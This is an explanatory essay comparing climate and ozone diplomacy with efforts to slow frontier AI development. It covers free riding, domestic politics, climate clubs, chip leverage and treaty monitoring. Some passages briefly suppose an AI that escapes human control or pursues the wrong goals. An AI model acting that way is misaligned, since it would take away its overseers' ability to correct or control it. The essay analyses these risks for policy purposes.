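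In the 1992 climate convention, governments promised to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but accepted no binding cuts. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to bring their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

The table shows fossil CO2 emissions in the year of each event. The figures up to 2015 are converted from tonnes of carbon in Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). The last figure is a projection from Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

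| Year | Event | Fossil CO2 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | First IPCC report | 22.7 |
| 1992 | Climate convention | 22.5 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 24.4 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 35.4 |
| 2026 | Latest projection | 38.2 |

Emissions are about 70% higher than in 1990, and nearly all of the growth came after Kyoto. Growth has slowed since the Paris Agreement. Fossil emissions rose 20% in the decade before it and 10% in the decade after, according to CICERO's *New figures confirm* (2025).

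Fossil fuel emissions are projected to fall 0.4% in 2026, partly because the war in Iran has made oil expensive. This would be the first yearly fall since the pandemic. Corinne Le Quéré, one of the researchers, expects emissions to rebound when the oil market calms down, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

### Waiting for other countries

Economists usually attribute slow climate policy to free riding. A tonne of CO2 does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone.

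Suppose ten equal countries can each cut emissions by a billion tonnes a year for $50 billion. Each tonne cut saves the world $100, or $10 per country. If all ten make the cut, each pays $50 billion and gains $100 billion. But a country that drops out while the other nine continue pays nothing and still gains $90 billion, which leaves it $40 billion better off. The advantage of dropping out is the same however many others take part, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

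The economist William Nordhaus proposed a remedy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of a club would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, no coalition that makes deep cuts lasts without penalties, but a modest tariff can hold a large one together.

In the example, an outsider joins the club only if the tariff would cost it more than $40 billion a year. Suppose each country exports $1 trillion a year, divided evenly among the other nine, and an outsider bears the full cost of a 10% tariff on its exports to club members. The tariff then costs an outsider about $11 billion a year for each member. An outsider facing three members loses $33 billion and stays out, but one facing four loses $44 billion and joins. The tariff therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game, in which a country does better by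 joining if enough others have joined.

No government has set up such a club. The nearest thing is the charge that the European Union began applying in January 2026 to the carbon emitted in making imports such as steel and cement. The charge depends on how the goods were made, so an exporting country can reduce it without joining anything.

The history of the Kyoto Protocol is the best evidence for free riding. China signed the protocol but had no duty to cut emissions because it counted as a developing country. Perlo (2025) recounts in *After Paris* that American politicians concluded a cap would badly hurt their economy if China could go on burning coal. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. The United States never ratified Kyoto. When Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, its environment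 minister said the protocol couldn't work without the United States and China.

### Conflict at home

Aklin and Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that this evidence is weaker than it looks. If fear of free riding drives policy, governments should respond to what other governments do, and do little until a treaty prevents cheating. Aklin and Mildenberger find that governments have often adopted climate policies regardless of what others did, with or without a treaty. They think conflict within each country between those who gain and those who lose from climate policy explains the record at least as well.

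Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991, all before the climate convention. After President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the EU and Japan still ratified it, and the EU opened its carbon market in 2005. According to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), 40 economies cut their fossil emissions significantly between 2016 and 2025 while continuing to grow, up from 22 in the previous decade. Those 40 produce about a quarter of the world's fossil emissions.

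Domestic politics also explains sudden reversals better. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later, after an election brought the opposition to power. The United States joined the Paris Agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. The American reversals followed changes of party in the White House, while other countries' emissions did not swing back and forth in that way.

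*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2020) describes climate politics as mainly a contest between owners of assets that speed up climate change, such as fossil fuel plants, and owners of assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property. Obstruction by the first group has been a large barrier to effective policy.

Kennard and Schnakenberg disputed Aklin and Mildenberger's reading in *Comment* (2023), and Aklin and Mildenberger replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). One difficulty for Aklin and Mildenberger is that free riding predicts some action, but too little. In the example with ten countries, each would still make any cut that cost less than the $10 a tonne it gains for itself. A modest carbon tax in Finland fits that prediction. So do falling emissions in 40 economies, if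 clean power has become cheap enough to be worth buying even without its climate benefits.

The two explanations are also hard to tell apart because domestic opponents of climate policy used the fear of free riding as an argument. In 1997 American industry groups spent about $13 million on advertisements against Kyoto with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". The Senate's unanimous vote that summer could therefore show that the United States feared Chinese free riding, or that coal, oil and car companies had found a persuasive way to defend their profits.

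### Which explanation fits AI?

A government can make rules for companies in its own country but not for other countries. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are all American, so Congress could end the race between them without a treaty. Only the competition with China resembles the free riding that Nordhaus wanted to solve. The table sorts some facts from earlier sections by which explanation they fit better.

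| Fact | Fits better | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and cited its rivals | Race between companies | The policy says one company's restraint would let careless rivals set the pace |
| Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it | Conflict at home | The companies that would have borne the costs resisted a rule the legislature had passed |
| The EU, China and California regulated AI without a treaty | Conflict at home | Governments acted without waiting for each other |
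| Bessent says the United States can't pause because China won't | Free riding between countries, or either | The argument also suits American companies that oppose rules |
| Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, but Congress has not limited it | Conflict at home | A few companies have a lot to lose, while the public's interest is spread thinly |

The third row is weaker evidence against free riding than it looks. None of the existing laws limits how fast a company can develop frontier models, so governments gave up little by acting alone, like a country that makes only its cheapest emission cuts. A government slowing its own developers while its rival continued would be much better evidence.

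The veto of SB 1047 is good evidence of domestic conflict, but the industry was divided, so this wasn't simply a contest between AI companies and the public. Coal companies had little reason to want a carbon price, whereas some AI companies would gain from a rule that slowed everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI now publicly favour common limits, and AI money funded both sides in the midterms.

The idea of competing asset owners describes AI better. The big technology companies are putting much of their capital spending into data centres that lose value if AI develops slowly. Since November, index funds have held Anthropic's shares, so many ordinary savers also have a small stake in fast growth. The people whose jobs, software or computer networks AI threatens have opposing interests, but most of them are not organised. If this conflict is the main obstacle to a speed limit, passing one gets harder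 every year that investment continues.

A country could overcome that obstacle alone. The first steps, such as winning elections, compensating some of the people the law would hurt and splitting the opposition, would be the same as for other difficult laws. Earlier estimates suggest that the United States could halve its AI research without losing its lead over China, so it could adopt a moderate limit without waiting for China. The free-riding explanation becomes more important for a strict limit, which would require waiting.

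A club for AI would need something to withhold from outsiders, and advanced chips are the obvious choice. But a penalty encourages a country to join only if joining would end it. The United States already restricts China's access to the best chips for reasons of military and economic rivalry. It has not offered to lift the restrictions in return for a limit on AI development, so China would gain no chips by accepting such a limit. For a club to work, American officials would have to be willing to sell China more chips, under inspection.

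*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten countries with large emissions on how people react to another government's climate pledge. Unconditional pledges increased support for ambitious policy abroad, but pledges of the form "we will if you will" did not. If the same is true of AI, Anthropic's unconditional delay in November should do more to win public support for a limit in other countries than its offer in June to slow down if all its rivals did. These experiments measured public opinion, though, and a rival company's board may care more about evidence that the delay is real.

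### Parallels that help explain the pace

Most writers who compare AI with climate change begin with voluntary promises. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, notes that climate change at least has the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and, in Australia, mandatory financial disclosures, while AI has mostly voluntary commitments. Chesterman also saw climate change as a warning of how badly global institutions handle such problems.

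This parallel explains part of the pace of AI deployment, because a company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic did in February. But the climate record doesn't show that voluntary promises are useless. Emissions have grown more slowly since the Paris Agreement, mainly because clean technology became cheap. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* estimates that solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did when the essay appeared. Governments can keep their promises much more easily when the alternative to coal costs less. Companies could likewise keep promises about AI more easily if safety work took less time.

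Perlo's account of Kyoto is a closer parallel. A rule that exempted a major competitor became impossible to defend in the Senate, and American politicians now object to AI limits that would leave out China for the same reason. He recommends that negotiators check what their own legislatures will accept before they sign. This is good advice under either explanation of Kyoto's failure, because the treaty needed the Senate's approval whether senators feared Chinese competition or opposition from American coal companies.

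Second Thoughts also argues that neither problem has a natural stopping point. Each extra tenth of a degree of warming does more harm, so 1.5°C is a useful target rather than a line between safety and disaster. Most harms from AI also grow gradually. There may be a point at which people lose control of it, but nobody knows where that is. This helps explain why competitors struggle to agree on a limit. OpenAI can propose one based on perplexity and another company can reasonably prefer a different number, just as countries argued for years over whether to aim for 1.5°C or 2°C.

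### Parallels that only look similar

AI summits, like climate summits, have produced declarations but no limits. Perlo counts 21 years of annual climate conferences before the Paris Agreement, whose targets are not binding. He thought the Paris AI summit of February 2025 was moving away from binding agreements, because the United States and Britain declined even to sign its declaration. He wanted governments to begin drafting an agreement at the next summit, so that a text would be ready if the dangers became obvious.

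A summit that sets no limits is a result of governments' reluctance, though, and does little to explain it. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, better summits would not have produced much faster climate policy, because the decisive arguments were in national legislatures. Perlo's suggestion would still be useful, since a draft shortens the delay after a crisis.

Chatonsky wants to copy another climate institution, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). His "Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence" would publish assessments perhaps every six months and be insulated from companies and from any single government. The UN General Assembly had already voted in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI. The IPCC's example suggests that such a panel can settle arguments about evidence, but a panel can't make governments act on its findings, and emissions grew by more than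 half after the IPCC's first report.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examined industry-sponsored doubt as a parallel between climate policy and AI in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). Tobacco and fossil fuel companies promoted doubt about the science to delay regulation. In 1995, for example, technical advisers to the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, told it that the basic science of the greenhouse effect could not be denied, but the group went on publicly questioning the case for action. Baum thought most scepticism about superintelligence was honest, but he warned that companies with large profits at stake could use it to delay regulation too.

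Baum's warning has come true only in part. Nvidia's chief executive and some investors, who profit from fast development, play down the danger. But several frontier developers publicise the risk, whereas for much of the history of climate change few people in the fossil fuel industry acknowledged the problem, as Second Thoughts notes. Perlo quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissing existential risk as "complete B.S.", but an opinion isn't insincere just because it suits an employer. No evidence like the 1995 advice has surfaced to show that an AI company spread doubts it had reason to think were false.

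A more common argument against limits on AI is that slowing down would only help China. This argument is closer to the 1997 slogan than to denial of the science, and it persuades even people who believe the warnings. Baum's parallel therefore explains some politicians' lack of urgency, but not why companies that believe in the danger keep building AI.

The last common parallel is that the harms seem distant. Chatonsky says he long thought of superhuman AI as something for his grandchildren, and realised only about a year earlier how wrong he was about the timing. Distance is a large part of why climate policy has been slow. At a discount rate of 3% a year, preventing $100 of damage in 50 years is worth only $23 today. But preventing the same damage in three years is worth $92, so someone who expects an AI catastrophe that soon can't use distance as a reason to wait. Politicians who ignore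 the warnings more likely doubt that the catastrophe will happen at all.

### Four lessons from energy policy

A 2026 essay in Resources, the magazine of the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, draws four lessons for AI from American energy and climate policy.

The first is that governments should act to prevent even an unlikely catastrophe. It relies on the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued in 2014 that uncertainty about extreme climate damage is a reason for strong policy. Suppose there is a 50% chance of losing 1% of everything we value and a 2% chance of losing all of it. The expected losses are 0.5% and 2%, so the unlikely disaster accounts for four fifths of the total. This is a reason for governments to act, but it doesn't explain why they haven't. The essay attributes the pace of AI deployment to a lack of federal rules, without which each company has "no incentive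 to slow". The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that this claim is slightly too strong.

The second lesson is that people accept big projects near their homes when they have a say and get something in return. Coal, oil and gas companies have long had local support because they bring jobs and pay for schools. Wind and solar developers learned to do the same, but data centre developers often have not. According to a report the essay cites, local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of data centre investment.

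The third is to share the profits. Alaska and Norway save part of their oil revenue in permanent public funds, and the essay suggests a tax on AI use to pay for a similar one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for such a fund. The fourth is to plan for people who lose their jobs by offering wage insurance, health coverage and training for growing industries.

These last three lessons would work differently for AI than for climate policy. Paying coal communities weakens opposition to a rule that reduces emissions, whereas paying towns that host data centres, or workers whom AI replaces, weakens opposition to AI itself and so could speed up development. Sharing AI's gains may be worthwhile because it is fair, but anyone who also wants slower development would have to pair it with a limit.

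The AI equivalent of paying coal communities would be compensating those who lose from a speed limit, mainly developers and their investors. Paying some of the world's richest companies to slow down would be hard to justify to voters. A government could instead offer them things they already want, such as protection from antitrust cases when they coordinate on safety, or one national rule in place of many state laws. The second offer would repeat a fight Congress has already had over AI, and it would be fair only if the national rule included the speed limit.

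## Where does the comparison with climate change fail?

Writers who find the climate comparison imperfect disagree about whether it understates or overstates the problem. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls AI "climate change on steroids", which implies that the comparison understates it. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a newsletter essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change, suggests that AI might be easier to solve because so few companies and states matter. Each can be right about some of the differences.

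### Decades against years

The greatest climate risks are decades or centuries away, while many people who warn about AI are worried about the next several years. This leaves governments less time to negotiate. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer, about two years after scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985. That is quick for a treaty, but if METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold in two years. The treaty's members also review its limits at least every four years, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*, while a limit on AI would need a review every few months.

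The speed of AI development also has an advantage, because even temporary restraint could be useful. The IPCC estimates that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so a one-year global halt in burning fossil fuels would avoid less than 0.02°C of warming. Amodei thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger from AI. If he is right that safety research can use the time, limiting AI would require a much shorter sacrifice than limiting emissions.

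Second Thoughts recommends that campaigners patiently build organisations and relationships with people in power rather than rush. This would prepare them well if the dangers arrive gradually, but it would be too slow if the worst of them comes in 2028.

### A few companies against billions of emitters

Limits on frontier AI would apply to a handful of companies, whereas climate policy has to reach every power station, car and farm. The supply of advanced AI chips is also concentrated, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. No company or country has comparable control over coal. This concentration is the clearest way in which AI is easier to restrain than emissions.

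Grey and Segerie (2025) say in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI involves more diverse actors than climate change. That may be true if you count everyone who adapts or uses models, but a speed limit would apply only to frontier developers.

The advantage could shrink as more companies learn to build powerful models. Researchers at GovAI, a think tank quoted in *Notes from the other existential risk*, argue that it will then be harder to control which systems people build, so societies should also prepare to absorb the harm. Climate campaigners resisted similar advice for years, and in 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness".

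A small industry can also organise against rules more easily. Epstein, Pérez and colleagues note in *Governing the Invisible Commons* that the few companies making CFCs were well placed to block a treaty, and that American and European governments supported them at first. Their opposition collapsed when DuPont, a leading producer, came out in favour of regulation.

### Producers who warn about their own product

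DuPont was slow to accept the danger of ozone depletion. In 1987, the year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, its representatives told Congress that there was no imminent crisis and that the science was not yet conclusive, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. At Anthropic, by contrast, concern about human extinction generally rises with seniority, according to Samuel Marks, who works on safety there and is quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Legislators who want to limit AI don't first have to overcome an industry that denies the danger.

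In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the AI industry's warnings about existential risk serve the same purpose as denial. Tobacco executives met in 1953 and decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings on smoking. He argues that AI executives draw attention to future catastrophes to make discrimination and deepfakes look minor and to make it seem that only their companies can control the AI they build. He points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed one. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning that September, praised its voluntary rules, and later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

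His account fits the EU's decision to postpone the AI Act's rules for systems used in hiring and credit scoring, though the official reason was that technical standards were unfinished. Even a sincere warning can have the effect he describes, so this difference from climate change helps people who want limits on frontier development more than people who want rules on present harms.

### Who would be hurt

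Climate change does most of its damage to poorer countries and later generations, so the owners of a coal company can expect to escape much of it. An AI catastrophe could kill developers and their investors along with everyone else. But in models of racing, this danger gives a company no reason to drop out if it would suffer the same loss whether or not it took part. Lesser harms from AI, such as lost jobs and hacked hospitals, still fall mainly on outsiders.

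The harm a country does to itself matters more when the country is large. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that ozone depletion threatened the United States so much, mainly through Americans' health, that cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile even if no other country had done so. The Montreal Protocol was therefore not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. By contrast, influential studies suggested that the Kyoto Protocol would cost Americans more than they gained even if every party complied.

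In the mid-1970s the United States accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use, so it could remove much of the danger alone. Its share of the computing power behind frontier AI is even larger. But each tonne of CFCs does its own damage, so an American cut helps regardless of what other countries do. If the main danger comes from the first AI that escapes control, American restraint may only postpone it until another country builds such an AI, so a government that acts alone would have to use the delay well.

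### No unit of danger

Greenhouse gases can be measured in a common unit, but nobody has one for AI, since perplexity and training computation each capture only part of what a model can do. The ozone treaty also relies on a common unit, ozone-depletion potential, which is the damage a tonne of a substance does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. The treaty gives halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, a value of 10, and HCFC-22, used in air conditioners, 0.055. A tonne of CFC-11 therefore counts the same as about 18 tonnes of HCFC-22, and each country can add up its total and report it every year.

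The lack of a unit of measurement makes restraint harder, and so does uncertainty about where the danger begins. Jehn (2026) explains a result about climate treaties by Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University. Suppose two countries know that disaster strikes if their combined emissions pass 100 units. This is an assurance game: if each emits 50, neither will emit more, because one more unit would ruin both.

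Now suppose the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120. At a combined 100, each extra unit adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If a unit earns its emitter 1 and each country would lose 30 in a disaster, the extra unit gives each country an average loss of 0.75. The emitter still gains 0.25, but the two countries together lose 0.5. Uncertainty has turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. AI developers are in this situation, because no test shows how capable a model can be before people lose control of it.

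Governments may also disagree about what to measure. An opinion piece in the Philippine newspaper Inquirer argues that climate change has measurable indicators while AI is "a blank canvas", and that countries now compete to define the risk.

### Less agreement about the science

Disagreement among AI researchers about whether catastrophe is likely gives reluctant politicians a better excuse to wait than they have on climate change, where scientists agree that people are warming the planet.

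People also disagree about whether AI, unlike climate change, lacks a clear remedy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that the answer to climate change was to "just stop burning carbon", whereas for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do" (Fortune, 2023). Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, thinks the two problems are more alike, because both lack political will more than technical solutions. Dahlgren quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, as saying there is now a list of about 40 measures that don't seem very hard and would probably remove much of the risk that AI pursues the wrong goals. If he is right, Hinton's contrast is out of date. But Shlegeris claims only that the measures would reduce the risk, so a government would still need to know when it had done enough.

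Epstein and colleagues credit a sense of crisis with moving governments to adopt the Montreal Protocol while the science was still uncertain. The crisis came from an actual hole in the ozone layer, which was larger than scientists had expected. AI's nearest equivalent so far is the attack on Hugging Face.

The ozone hole was also easy to picture. Jehn reports an argument that people understood it as a hole in a protective shield, familiar from science fiction, and that they could act on it by, for example, avoiding products with CFCs. Films have made rogue AI equally familiar, yet only 27% of people in an Anthropic survey cited in *Notes from the other existential risk* worried about it, while 64% worried about job losses. Individuals also can't do much about rogue AI, since a customer who leaves one frontier developer usually joins another.

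### What would replace frontier AI?

Solar panels and wind turbines produce the same electricity as coal, but frontier models have no such obvious substitute. Some people who favour limits, including Tegmark, think narrower AI tools could provide most of the benefits, such as new medicines. Developers who hope that general systems will do the work of whole laboratories disagree. *Notes from the other existential risk* adds that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, so the case for restraint is harder to make with AI.

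On the other hand, pacing AI development takes away nothing that people already have. A country that closes its coal plants has to replace their electricity immediately, while one that delays the next generation of AI can keep using the current one. Delay reduces future benefits and hurts companies that have already invested in expectation of them.

For the racing explanation, the largest difference is the prize for being first. A frontier developer may capture its rivals' customers by releasing a better model first, but a country doesn't capture its neighbours' markets by burning its coal first. In environmental policy, the prize has often gone to whoever developed the solution, such as the companies that made cheap solar panels, while in AI it goes to whoever builds the dangerous product.

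### Would Montreal's recipe work for AI?

The Montreal Protocol is the best test of whether environmental policy offers lessons for AI, because competing countries and companies gave up a profitable technology. According to *World Ozone Day* (Banerjee, 2025), 198 parties have ratified the protocol, which covers about 100 substances. By 2010 they had phased out 98% of the substances it then controlled.

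Barrett attributes this to a design that relied on coordination instead of goodwill (Gorecki 2019, *Scott Barrett is Not Hopeful About Climate Change, But He is Determined*). Members agreed to limit production and consumption of the chemicals and restricted trade in them with countries outside the treaty. Each country that joined made it costlier for the others to stay out.

| What made Montreal work | Does AI meet the condition? |
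|---|---|
| A few companies made most of the chemicals | Yes, at the frontier |
| Producers could sell substitutes | Not clearly |
| Members restricted trade with outsiders | It is possible with chips, but no agreement exists for countries to join |
| Rich countries paid poorer ones to comply and gave them more time | No, though a limit on frontier development would depend on it less |

The fourth condition matters less because few poor countries could build frontier models. They might still want something, such as cheap access to safe models, in return for refusing to host developers who were avoiding the limit. Money would not persuade China, which wants chips.

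The second condition depends partly on how DuPont changed its mind. According to Jehn, DuPont supported regulation only after it had substitutes to sell. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) reports that workable substitutes were announced shortly after the signing, although DuPont had called them technically impossible for years. Epstein and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether the substitutes led to the rules or the reverse. If the rules led to the substitutes, a limit on AI could also push companies to develop safer methods that they now consider impractical.

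Substitutes can bring their own dangers, though. The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to reduce them. If narrower AI tools replaced general models, regulators would have to check them too, since a specialised biology model could help someone make a weapon.

Trade measures suit AI better than they suit climate change. Countries use fossil fuels to make almost everything they trade, whereas AI depends on a narrow class of chips, much as refrigerators depended on CFCs. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy. A threat to withhold chips is credible because the United States already withholds them. China would see the threat as less legitimate if it looked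 like a way to preserve the American lead.

The Montreal Protocol also had the backing of the United States, which was then the dominant superpower and wanted to curb CFCs, according to RenewEconomy's *Why we may never get a Montreal protocol for climate change*. The Trump administration has so far refused any binding limit on AI. The small number of AI producers and the concentrated supply of chips make a treaty feasible, but it is not likely without American support.

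### China's climate record

Many climate campaigners once considered China an obstacle. For years it refused binding targets, and it contributed to the collapse of the 2009 Copenhagen summit. *Notes from the other existential risk* reports that China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. The essay concludes that treating a rival as a permanent adversary could be harmful.

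China's climate record is a limited precedent for AI. China is still by far the largest emitter, and by the essay's own account its plans for reaching net zero fall well short. Its change of course shows that a rival will act constructively when doing so is profitable. China earns money from solar panels, but slowing frontier AI would create no comparable export industry.

The ozone treaty is a closer parallel because it sets a binding limit. In the 2010s, scientists found that CFC-11 emissions were rising again and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Outsiders could detect the cheating by sampling the air, without China's permission. No such test exists for secret AI development, so an agreement would need inspections or some other way to monitor data centres.

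In December 2026 Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that there was little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI. He proposed an international body to set standards, modelled on those that govern global finance. The ozone negotiators also began modestly. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required no cuts in CFCs, but it set up the monitoring and data exchange that countries would need when they agreed to cuts two years later.
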